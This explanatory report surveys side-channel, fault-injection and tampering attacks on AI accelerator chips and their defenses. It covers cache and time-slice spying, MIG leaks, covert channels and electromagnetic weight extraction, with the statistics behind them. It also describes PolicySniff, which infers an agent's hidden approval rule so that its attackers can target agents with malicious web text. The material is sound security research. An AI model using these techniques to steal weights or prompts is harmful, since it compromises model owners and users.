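# Hardware tampering and side-channel attacks on AI accelerator chips: detection and response

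## AI accelerator hardware and who can attack it

An AI accelerator is a chip built or used for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and various custom chips are also accelerators. Attackers can target this hardware without relying on a software bug. As with any electronics, an accelerator's timing, current draw and radio emissions vary slightly depending on what it computes, and an observer can sometimes work out the data from those variations. The chip can also make mistakes when its supply voltage dips or when someone disturbs its memory, and people who handle it before or after delivery can change the hardware itself.

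Attackers usually want a model's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's basic structure, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. Prompts are also worth stealing because they can contain medical records or company secrets. Other attackers want the model to give wrong answers.

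### One request through a server

NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, is a good example because outside researchers have studied its security design closely. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell and Rubin.

A user's prompt reaches the server over an encrypted network connection. The server's software decrypts it in main memory, the memory attached to the central processor (CPU). Main memory then holds both the plaintext prompt and the keys for the connection. The model's weights pass through the same memory when the server loads them from disk. If the company stores the weights encrypted, the decryption key is there too. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read all of this.

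The prompt travels from main memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link for add-in cards. The GPU can fetch data from main memory without the CPU's help, and a unit called the IOMMU limits which parts of that memory it can access. Traffic on the link is unencrypted by default. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) acknowledge in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that devices that record this traffic are common laboratory equipment. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the 2021 Hermes attack, which extracted entire neural networks from PCIe traffic. Confidential computing, a mode that shields a workload from the machine's operator, encrypts the data on this link.

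A model's weights normally cross the PCIe link once, when the server loads the model, and then stay on the GPU. An eavesdropper who starts recording after that captures prompts, replies and commands, but no weights until the server loads the model again. A prompt of a thousand tokens (word fragments, each coded as a number) takes up a few kilobytes.

All code and data on the GPU go into device memory. The server version of the H100 has 80 GB of HBM, in five stacks inside the same package as the processor (NVIDIA, 2022). Many workstation cards instead use GDDR, which consists of separate memory chips soldered to the board around the processor. Device memory holds weights, prompts and activations, which are the intermediate results of the computation, including stored results for earlier parts of a conversation. All of it is plaintext, with or without confidential computing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap,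 and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU needs code and data to be in plaintext in its device memory to process them.

The chip does its arithmetic in 132 compute units called streaming multiprocessors. Each has 256 KB of fast local memory, and all of them share a 50 MB cache for recently used data. Data in the cache arrives measurably sooner than data from HBM. A large model's weights fill tens of gigabytes, far more than the cache can hold, so they stream through it repeatedly as the model produces its reply, in a pattern that follows the network's layers. This pattern leaves traces in both timing and power use.

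Operators split a model that is too big for one GPU across several GPUs, which pass activations to each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's interconnect. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that this traffic is unencrypted on Hopper, even when eight GPUs run together in a protected mode, and that Blackwell encrypts it. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protected operation to a whole rack. These claims all come from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues could attach only one GPU to their protected virtual machine, so their experiments did not test NVLink.

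The reply follows the prompt's path in reverse. It crosses PCIe as numbers, then stays in main memory as text until the server encrypts it for the network.

### Power, firmware and management

Attackers can exploit parts of the server that never process the prompt, such as the voltage regulators on the board, which convert the incoming supply to the roughly one volt that the chip needs. The current through them rises and falls with the chip's arithmetic, so measuring it gives information about the data. An attacker can also cause errors by briefly lowering the voltage, because a circuit with too little voltage may not finish a step before the next clock tick and can leave a wrong value behind.

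Three small processors on the H100 handle its security. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. The third, SEC2, decrypts and verifies incoming data and apparently produces the attestation report, a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware. The signature traces back to a secret that NVIDIA burns into the silicon during manufacture. These processors and the chip's copy engines share temporary keys with the driver on the CPU side, and the keys that Gu and colleagues list add up to 44. NVIDIA documents little of this. The researchers inferred most of it by intercepting exchanges between the driver and the chip and comparing them with patents. They also found that NVIDIA's patents and a talk by its engineers differ on which processor handles attestation.

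Some firmware, the built-in software of such processors, is stored off the chip. The driver package includes the firmware for the GPU System Processor, and the driver copies it into unprotected main memory at startup. The chip runs this firmware only after checking NVIDIA's signature. That check is reliable only if the first code the chip runs and the keys stored on it are sound, so engineers call them the root of trust.

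Servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians use it to turn the server on and off, update firmware and read temperatures remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that BMC access in the wrong hands can be "catastrophic", but that in confidential mode the GPU gives the BMC only general data about the card's health.

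### Reading, disturbing, altering

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or radio emission, that reveals what a chip is processing. An attacker who uses a side channel reads information without changing it. In fault injection, the attacker forces the chip to compute or store a wrong value, for instance with a voltage dip or with Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly activating the rows next to it. Tampering is an unauthorized change to a chip, board, firmware or stored data.

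The categories overlap a little. A flipped bit in a stored weight starts as an injected fault, and it is also tampering for as long as the wrong weight stays in memory. Sources also define the categories differently. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), counts fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack because an attacker can use it to make a chip leak more. Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss the BMC under side channels, although it is a deliberately built management interface. The narrower definitions are more useful for detection because, as Mohammadi and colleagues observe, passive listening is hard to notice, while interference often leaves traces.

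### Four attackers

What an attacker can try depends first of all on access.

A tenant rents time on a machine that other customers also use. He can run his own programs but has no administrator rights or physical access. If he shares a GPU with his victim, he can time how much the victim's work slows down his own, or try to flip bits in the memory they share. Gu and colleagues note that published attacks of this kind typically assume that both parties have direct access to the same GPU. Cloud providers can also assign whole GPUs to one customer, which removes most of this attacker's opportunities. However, the H100 can be shared, since its owner can partition it into as many as seven separate instances.

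The host's operator controls the operating system, the software that runs the virtual machines, and usually the BMC. The operator may be the cloud company, a dishonest administrator, or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account. With confidential computing off, the operator can read and change the GPU's device memory through PCIe, and so has little need for side channels. With it on, the operator can still try to install different firmware, detach the GPU and attach it elsewhere, or cut the power. NVIDIA's design does not guarantee that the service will keep running if the operator attacks it.

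Attackers with physical access can attach instruments to the hardware. They include a technician with ten minutes at an open rack, a thief with a stolen card and unlimited time, and even the lawful owner, if the chip is supposed to enforce rules against its owner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that work only with a valid license. The hardest case it considers is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. The threats it lists include glitches, probing for secret keys, and editing circuits with a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire parts of a chip.

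Confidential computing protects against only some physical attacks. NVIDIA's stated goals include protection against an interposer, a device placed between two components to record or change the signals between them, on PCIe or main memory, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues argue that probes on HBM can be left out because the packaging is dense and opening it would very likely destroy the chip. This is a good argument for a thief with a single card, but a weaker one for a government that can lose a few hundred cards in the attempt.

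The fourth attacker works in the supply chain, at a design firm, a factory, an assembler, a shipper or a repair shop. He can insert a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to the circuit) or alter the board or its firmware before the buyer first switches it on. He may never need to go near the data center, but he has to choose what to change early, often without knowing which machine the part will end up in or what it will run.

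| Attacker | Reading | Disturbing | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant on a shared chip | Timing of shared caches, memory and task switches | Rowhammer | Stored data, if a flipped bit lands there |
| Operator of the host | Device memory directly if confidential computing is off; otherwise traffic patterns and management data | Clock and power settings, where software can change them | Model files; firmware, if signature checks fail |
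| Holder of the hardware | Power and radio measurements; recorded bus traffic | Voltage, clock and electromagnetic pulses | Swapped parts; circuit edits |
| Supply-chain insider | A Trojan that leaks data | A Trojan that causes errors when triggered | Chip, board or firmware before delivery |

Attackers lower in the table can often, but not always, do what those above them can. For example, a thief with a stolen card can't eavesdrop on a victim's prompts, because nobody is using the card any more.

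### People, time and money

An attacker's level of access does not indicate their skill or budget. RAND's 2024 study introduced a scale for these, with five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research ideas, reproduces the definitions unchanged.

| Level | Typical operation | People and time | Budget, up to |
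|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Routine work of leading state agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top priority of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

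Insiders don't fit neatly into RAND's attacker categories. RAND puts them in OC3 with syndicates, which have far more money and expertise, because defending against either costs about the same. For hardware, it is better to assess access and resources separately, since a data-center technician may have an amateur's budget and still be able to touch the machine. Supply-chain attacks on hardware depend more on resources. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged these attacks much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the factory contacts or the ability to sustain a long operation.

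Experts disagree about how feasible side-channel attacks are. Side channels were among the topics that most divided the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study. These experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. The resulting feasibility scores mostly assume a victim with the defenses of an average technology company, so they do not describe a hardened data center.

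RAND paired each capacity with a security level, and Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop OC5. Later work has focused mainly on the security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the requirements that take years to plan, such as hardware procurement and building construction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for facilities at that level and argues that they can be built now with proven technology.

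### Edge boards, workstation cards and data-center accelerators

Researchers experiment on three classes of hardware. An edge board is a small computer for a camera, drone or robot, often with a CPU and GPU that share one chip and one memory. A workstation card plugs into a desktop machine and usually has GDDR memory. A data-center accelerator such as the H100 typically has HBM memory and is installed in a server with several others.

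Physical measurements are easiest on the edge board because it has few compute units, so each operation makes up a larger share of the total current. On an H100, 132 units switch at once, and any single weight accounts for only a tiny part of the current. Mohammadi and colleagues add that mixed number formats, compiler optimizations and hardware scheduling make the signal noisier. A large chip may still leak, since an attacker can average many measurements, but a result from the edge board has to be tested on the large chip before anyone claims it holds there.

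GDDR and HBM memory are built differently, and products also differ in whether they use ECC, extra stored bits that let memory detect or correct flipped bits. A successful Rowhammer attack on one card is therefore weak evidence about another. Probing differs too, because GDDR connections run across the board while HBM connections stay inside the package. The classes of card are also starting to overlap. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the RTX PRO 6000 among the Blackwell products with confidential computing. That card uses GDDR, so the argument that packaging keeps probes away from the memory does not apply to it.

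Results from data centers don't always apply to small devices either. A timing attack by one customer on another is irrelevant to a drone that runs only one owner's software. But anyone who picks up the drone can attach a probe to it, which is much harder to do in a guarded building.

Readers can learn little about the hardware or who could attack it from the word "GPU" in a paper's title. Mohammadi and colleagues sort attacks by type of chip, and their GPU category includes both electromagnetic attacks, which they consider especially effective on embedded hardware, and a cache attack across several GPUs in one system. Even "H100" is ambiguous, because the server version has 132 compute units and HBM3 memory, while the plug-in card sold under the same name has 114 and the older HBM2e.

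## Timing leaks between workloads on a shared GPU

Two programs on the same GPU compete for its caches, memory and compute units. When one program is busy, the other slows down slightly, so a tenant who times his own program can learn something about his neighbor's.

A cache is the simplest example. It consists of many small sets, and every memory address belongs to one of them. Suppose a set has room for four blocks of data, called lines. The observer fills the set with four lines of his own and waits while the victim runs. If the victim reads an address that belongs to this set, the cache has to drop one of the observer's lines to make room. The observer then times how long each of his four lines takes to read. If one is slow, the victim probably used the set, and if all four are fast, the victim did not. Researchers call this method Prime+Probe and used it on many CPUs before GPUs. Repeating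 it over many sets shows the observer which parts of memory the victim used, but not what they contained.

Such a map is useful only if the victim's memory use depends on something secret. Ordinary matrix multiplication reads every weight regardless of the prompt, so the map mostly shows the model's shape. But engineers speed up language models by skipping work that a particular prompt doesn't need, so the prompt affects what the hardware does. Two of the recent attacks below exploit such shortcuts.

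### Caches

Prime+Probe is harder on a GPU than the example suggests. Programs usually take turns on the chip, and a typical workload touches nearly every cache set in one turn, so the observer has to estimate how heavily the victim used each set.

*SPARLEAK* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a timing attack on a shortcut called sparse attention. To produce each new token, a language model normally rereads the results it has stored for all the earlier tokens. With sparse attention, it reads only those that seem relevant, for example the top tenth. In the paper's scenario, a service puts the same public instructions before every user's question. The question is secret, but its topic, such as asthma or obesity, affects which parts of the instructions the model reads and therefore which pages of memory it accesses.

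Their spy was an ordinary program on the same unpartitioned NVIDIA L20, a data-center card with 48 GB of memory. It monitored the cache while the model processed the prompt, then the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) while the model generated its reply. The TLB stores recently used address translations and leaks information much as a cache does. Each page holds several tokens, so the researchers estimated the finer pattern statistically and trained a classifier on the result.

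On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the classifier identified attributes of the question, such as the user's illness or age, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. It identified the illness correctly in 80.5% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. A random guess among the 60 possible illnesses would be right less than 2% of the time. The near-perfect scores for gender are less impressive because it had only two possible values. The weakest result was 55.2% for blood type, where a random guess would be right about one time in eight.

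The attack also recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the model's replies, but this figure needs more caution. The classifier could recover only tokens on a fixed list, which Chen and colleagues had compiled from earlier replies on the same kind of task. They also created the medical questions by inserting patient attributes into templates that a language model had written, so the questions probably vary less than what real patients type.

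Consumer chips have a version of this problem that most servers don't. On Apple's M1, the CPU and GPU share a large cache, and *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) monitored the GPU's use of it from an ordinary CPU program with no access to the GPU. On two very small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, the attack correctly identified up to 94.8% of the keywords in prompts and 88.9% of the tokens in replies. The attacker would be a malicious app on someone's laptop. The result does not carry over to an H100 in an ordinary server, because the H100's cache is on its own chip, away from the CPU.

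### Time slices

An attacker can also learn about another program's workload from how long its turns on the GPU last. By default, a scheduler inside an NVIDIA GPU gives each program a short slice of time before switching to the next. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, found the maximum length of a slice and used it to work out how long the other program's slices lasted, which shows how its workload rises and falls. They used this to recover neural networks with an average F1 score of 94.40% (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect). With background noise, the score fell to 73.74%. The method doesn't depend on contention for any particular cache, so separating the two programs' caches would not stop it if they still take turns.

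In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) adapted the same tool to attack AI agents, language models that can take actions such as deleting files. An agent's hidden instructions may tell it to ask for approval before a risky action, or to go ahead without asking. An attacker who wants to trick agents with malicious text on a web page would want to know which ones don't ask.

The model in this study was a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The approval rule influenced which experts the model used, and the software ran each of them as a separate job, so the rule affected the timing. On an A100, the H100's predecessor, the spy told the two settings apart with 94.17% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each setting), compared with 50% for guessing. It still reached 88.82% on tasks where the agent would do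 the same thing under both settings.

However, the spying tripled the victim's median response time, from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, and most operators would investigate a slowdown that large. Chen and colleagues slowed their victim by less than 8%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

### Links between GPUs and host memory

Giving each tenant a separate GPU removes the shared caches and time slices, but the GPUs may still share a link. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) described cache attacks from one GPU on another in the same machine. *NVBleed* (2025) examined two generations of NVLink and found that information leaks through delays when several programs use the link at once and through the link's own counters. Its five demonstrations include one attack between virtual machines. Newer systems may be harder to attack. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024)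 notes that a cross-GPU cache attack needs access to the other GPU's memory over NVLink, which the H100's confidential mode may not allow.

Sharing main memory is harder to avoid. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, put the spy and the victim on separate GPUs with no NVLink between them. When a GPU reads or writes main memory, the IOMMU checks the address against tables that are also in main memory. The two GPUs had separate IOMMUs, but all of their traffic went through one memory controller. The spy's reads took longer when the victim used many different pages, apparently because the victim's IOMMU had to consult the tables more often.

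The leak seems to come from the address translation unit, which also stops a GPU from reading memory it shouldn't. Nobody observed the table lookups directly, but the controls make this explanation convincing. At the same transfer rate of 4 GB per second, a victim that spread its data over many pages delayed the spy's reads by a median of 80 nanoseconds more than one that reused a small region. Turning address translation off removed the signal, and turning it back on restored it. In a server with two processors, a victim whose traffic went through the other memory controller changed the read time by less than a nanosecond.

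Language models that don't fit on the GPU keep some of their data in main memory and write to it continually as they produce a reply. The spy estimated the length of the reply from how long these writes continued. On five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Short replies are often refusals, so the spy could also infer whether the model had refused a request, except on models that write long refusals. The balanced accuracy of this inference reached 0.955, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

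Song and colleagues ran their experiments on RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000 cards, all of which use GDDR memory. The type of GPU memory probably matters little, because the contention occurs outside the GPU. How the model uses main memory matters more. The researchers also tested vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, with an add-on that stores data off the GPU. Its traffic came in short bursts, and they could not detect a usable signal.

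### Partitioned GPUs

NVIDIA addresses the problem with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature introduced with the A100 in 2020 that partitions the GPU into instances. Each instance has its own compute units, slices of the large shared cache, memory controllers and paths between them. Tenants in different instances share no cache sets, so Prime+Probe doesn't work between them. Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed this on an H100 in *Behind Bars* (2026).

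They also found that MIG does not isolate the effects of memory barriers, the instructions programs use to make sure earlier memory operations have finished before later ones begin. On the H100, a barrier in one instance takes effect in the cache slices of every instance. A certain kind of read in the neighboring instance then consistently takes about 0.7% longer.

The GPU driver triggers these barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, a single GPU routine such as one matrix multiplication. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 kernels. The timing of the launches differs between models, and it changes when a model finishes processing the prompt and starts generating the reply. From this timing, Gu, Levine and colleagues identified which of 20 models the victim was running with an F1 score of 94.28%, where guessing would be right about 5% of the time.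 For GPT-Neo replies of 30 to 100 tokens, they also determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time. They did not recover any text, but the lengths of the prompt and reply can suggest the type of task. A summary, for example, usually has a long prompt and a short reply.

The attack also worked on the H200. It failed on the older A100 and A30, because launching a kernel doesn't trigger barriers on those chips. This is awkward for NVIDIA, which designed the newer version of MIG to support confidential computing and describes cache side channels as mitigated there. The researchers could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combines them. They found the leak with every driver they tried, all released between August 2024 and July 2025.

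MIG has had other gaps. On the A100 generation, it left one level of the TLB shared, though NVIDIA says the H100 generation fixed this. All instances also share the PCIe link to the CPU, and *Veiled Pathways* demonstrated spying across instances through contention for its bandwidth, without administrator rights. Virtual machines can leak too. At the NDSS security conference in 2026, Jin, Guo and Zhang presented two attacks between virtual machines sharing a virtualized NVIDIA GPU, both through the TLB.

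New hardware can add more shared parts. NVIDIA's GH200 puts a CPU and a Hopper GPU on one module. It counts how often the GPU uses each region of memory and automatically moves frequently used data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that all MIG instances share one pool of counters and the driver that responds to them. From one instance, they could identify which of ten GPU programs was running in another with 94% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. They also estimated how many tokens a language model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

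NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The first reason is fair, since the study recovered lengths and program types but no text. The second doesn't apply, because the attack did not rely on tenants sharing NVLink.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also crosses the MIG boundary. It targets models with recurrent state, which compress the earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers. The researchers inferred a user's age on a partitioned A100 while the model processed only public follow-up questions. Their spy measured the power use of the whole card rather than timing. The service also had to let the spy add requests to the victim's session, which few services would let a stranger do.

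Two cooperating programs can use any of these effects to send each other messages through a covert channel. Malicious code inside the victim's instance could, for example, signal to an accomplice in a neighboring one. The channel in *Behind Bars* carried at most 1.57 kilobits per second, and the fastest one in *PAGE404* carried 15.5 kilobits per second with some errors. At these speeds, encryption keys are at more risk than model weights. Either channel could send a 256-bit key in under a second, but the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than two years over the first and about twelve weeks over the second.

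### What the attacker needs in advance

High success rates in these studies depend on preparation, and on a victim that behaves in a certain way.

| Study | Spy's position | Preparation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Same unpartitioned L20 | About 1 hour of recordings for attributes, 13 to 20 hours for reply tokens, per model | Fixed public instructions; the model keeps running between requests |
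| Fu, Shao and colleagues | Same A100, in the same instance if partitioned | Recordings of both settings on the exact task | One request at a time; no third program in the instance |
| Gu, Levine and colleagues | Another instance of an H100 | 300 recordings of each of 20 models | One request at a time, for exact lengths |
| Song and colleagues | Another GPU on the same memory controller | Calibration on one run of the victim's model | Steady writes to main memory; failed on about a third of new runs |

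An amateur could prepare the attack with a day of recordings on one GPU, which can often be his own. Keeping the model's weights secret does not necessarily prevent the attack. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who had no copy of the weights but could send his own questions to the service while the spy recorded the effects. Accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points, although such an attacker has to make the recordings on the victim's GPU.

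Getting onto the victim's GPU is the harder part. The researchers ran both the spy and the victim programs themselves, so their success rates apply only once an attacker has found the right machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier studies that did this in commercial clouds, but it takes time and luck when a provider moves customers between machines or has thousands of identical GPUs.

The classifiers also choose from a fixed list, so one trained on 20 models will assign one of those 20 names to a model outside that list, unless the spy adds a way to detect unfamiliar models. PolicySniff had only two possible answers, and its spy knew the task and the order of the requests.

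Busy services are harder to spy on because they process many users' requests together in a batch. Gu, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a spy would then see a collection of reply lengths without knowing which belongs to which prompt, but they argue that people use MIG mainly for light loads, where single requests are common. This seems right, and it suggests that companies running a small model on a rented fraction of a GPU have the most reason to worry. A large commercial model that fills several servers is not a target for most of these methods.

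### Data left in memory

Programs on a shared GPU can also leak data much more directly. If the GPU doesn't clear its memory when one program finishes, the next can read what is left.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), of the security company Trail of Bits, showed in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear the fast local memory in their compute units between programs. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, a second program could read about 181 MB of leftover data while a 7-billion-parameter model generated a single reply, which was enough to reconstruct the reply. They did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs.

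Apple fixed LeftoverLocals in its A17 and M3 chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD chose a mode that clears the memory between programs, but an administrator has to turn it on. The flaw is therefore mostly a problem for old or unpatched devices. Once it was known, the fix was obvious, because a GPU can overwrite old data before the next program starts. Timing leaks have no such simple fix because they come from sharing the hardware itself.

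### Defenses and their cost

The surest defense is to give each customer a whole GPU. This costs almost nothing extra for a customer who fills the GPU anyway, but it is expensive for small workloads, because an H100 that could serve seven tenants now serves one and may sit mostly idle. Tenants also still share main memory. When Song and colleagues placed tenants on separate memory controllers, their spy did no better than guessing. In a two-processor server, this can mean one tenant per processor. Renting out the entire server achieves the same result at a higher price.

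Partitioning with MIG is the cheaper compromise. It stops ordinary Prime+Probe between tenants, and the remaining leaks mostly reveal which model is running and how long its replies are. Gu, Levine and colleagues describe two ways for customers to hide that as well. They can combine many short kernels into a few long ones, which takes a lot of engineering and is difficult with NVIDIA's closed libraries. Or they can issue extra memory barriers at random to mask the real ones. Barriers slow down the instance that issues them far more than its neighbors, so this option only makes sense for a customer who can pay for a second instance to issue the extra ones.

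Constant-time programming addresses the cause of timing leaks. Cryptographers write code that performs the same operations in the same order whatever the secret key is, and a language model could likewise read the same memory whatever the prompt is. But a model that normally saves work by reading only a tenth of the stored tokens would then have to read them all, or make dummy reads of the rest. Chen and colleagues tried a partial version, replacing some of the selected tokens with random ones, but it reduced answer quality too much to be practical. With 30% replaced, the attack's overall success on one model fell from 90% to 73%, while the model's ROUGE score, which measures overlap with a reference text, fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

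Removing the secret from the computation can be easier than closing the timing leak. In the PolicySniff study, Fu, Shao and colleagues moved the approval rule out of the model's instructions and into a separate trusted program that checks each action afterwards. Their timing classifier stopped working, and the agent's decisions still followed the rule. The separate program needs reliable information about what each action does and who authorized it, which is realistic for a fixed list of actions but much harder for an agent that can run any command.

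Layout obfuscation is designed to protect a model's weights from theft, not to stop timing attacks. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, scatter the weights around device memory and shuffle the order of the layers, so that someone who records the PCIe link or copies the memory gets scrambled data. They claim speeds close to normal, compared with a 10–20% increase in response time that they cite for confidential computing. Their stated aim is to make theft harder, and they don't claim to make it impossible. Scattering the weights doesn't change the length of a reply, and it would not hide the timing of kernel launches.

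## Reading models through power use and electromagnetic emissions

The timing attacks above need a spy program on the victim's machine. An attacker who can hold a probe near the chip doesn't need one, because the current through the chip depends on the numbers it is processing, including the model's weights.

### Why the signal follows the data

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire, which holds a little electric charge. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, a transistor connects the wire to the power supply and charge flows in. When it changes back, another transistor drains the charge to ground. A bit that keeps its value needs almost no current, so the current in each clock cycle rises roughly in proportion to the number of bits that change.

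If a register, a small store for one number, holds 0011, overwriting it with 0001 changes one bit, and overwriting it with 1100 changes four. Engineers call the number of changed bits the Hamming distance. A simpler prediction, the Hamming weight, counts the ones in the new value, regardless of the old value.

An attacker can measure the supply current directly or pick up its magnetic field with a small coil. The coil is often better because it doesn't require cutting into the supply line and can sit over one part of the chip, whereas the supply current is the total for the whole chip.

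The signal also depends on which operation the chip is carrying out (Nagpal, 2024, *Power Analysis Attacks*, lecture at Graz University of Technology). Operations are easier to recognize than data. A recording of one run, called a trace, often shows where each layer of a network begins and ends, but finding a single weight takes statistical analysis of many traces.

### Guessing one weight

A neural network layer multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products in steps. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate the running sum the chip would get for each input, and predict how many bits would change. The attacker repeats this for every possible value of the weight and keeps the one whose predictions best match the power or electromagnetic traces.

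In this toy example, a register starts at zero, so the 1s in the sum are the bits that change.

| Input | Sum if the weight is 3 | Ones | Sum if the weight is 5 | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000011 | 2 | 000101 | 2 |
| 3 | 001001 | 2 | 001111 | 4 |
| 5 | 001111 | 4 | 011001 | 3 |
| 7 | 010101 | 3 | 100011 | 3 |

The weight is more likely to be 3 if the signal is strongest for input 5, and more likely to be 5 if it is strongest for input 3. The method cannot distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 6 at this step, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits and so gives the same counts. Later steps can separate such guesses, since the chip adds the next product to a number already in the register.

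Working through the running sums also keeps the search small, because the attacker can guess the weights one at a time. Nine 16-bit weights then take at most nine rounds of 65,536 guesses, whereas guessing them all together would mean searching 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations, far too many to try.

To compare guesses, the attacker calculates the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the measurements m at one moment in the traces:

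r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here i indexes the traces, and p̄ and m̄ are averages. The result, r, ranges from −1 to 1, the two values a perfect prediction would give. A wrong guess should give a value near 0. On a GPU, even the right guess gives a value close to 0, because thousands of other bits change at the same moment. With r = 0.01, the predicted bits account for one ten-thousandth of the variance in the signal.

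### How many traces it takes

A correlation calculated from n traces varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n when r is small. The gap between the right guess's score and a wrong guess's score therefore has a standard deviation of about √(2/n). For the right guess to score higher with 99.99% confidence, r has to be 3.72 times the standard deviation of the gap. Solving for n gives 2 × 3.72² / r², or about 28/r².

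An attacker needs about 280,000 traces when the correlation r is 0.01 and about 7 million when it is 0.002. Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, so a slightly better probe position or prediction can save days of recording.

The rule compares the right guess with only one wrong guess. If there are 35,000 wrong guesses and each has a 0.01% chance of scoring higher than the right one, three or four of them typically will. Being 99.99% sure that the right guess will outscore all of them takes roughly two and a half times as many traces. Some wrong guesses also lead to nearly the same predictions as the right one, which makes them harder to rule out.

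An attacker can't stop measuring as soon as one guess ranks first. *Success through confidence*, a paper on attacks against the AES cipher, gives an example in which the top-ranked guess was correct after 280 measurements and wrong after 420. Researchers in a laboratory can check their guesses against the true weights, but an attacker has to judge from the data whether the top-ranked guess is right.

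### Weights from Jetson boards

Researchers had already recovered weights from microcontrollers and from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure. GPUs run faster than these chips and do much more at once. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was apparently the first attack to recover weights from an NVIDIA GPU through its electromagnetic emissions. The researchers attacked a Jetson Nano, an edge board with a single streaming multiprocessor. They used a small magnetic probe and a laboratory oscilloscope, and collected and processed 15 million traces over 10 days. The network in this first experiment had two layers with five weights each.

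The later version, which Horvath and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025, used a real network design, EfficientNet-B0. The researchers removed the heat sinks from two boards and cooled the boards with a fan. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 parameters, all 8-bit weights, from the first layer. Each weight took about 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

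The whole network has millions of parameters, and those in this test were random rather than trained. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and has a second board of the same type to practice on, changing one weight at a time to see where in the trace the signal changes.

Recording further layers would not necessarily take more traces, since every run of the network passes through every layer. Computation is the bigger problem. In the deeper layers of the 8-bit version, each running sum depends on four unknown weights, so an attacker would have to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Horváth and colleagues could not afford this, but they think a well-funded company or state could. Recording more layers would also take more storage, and 20 million traces of the first layer alone take about 8 terabytes at one byte per sample.

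In March 2026, several of the same researchers attacked Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic on modern NVIDIA GPUs. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network on the Jetson Orin Nano.

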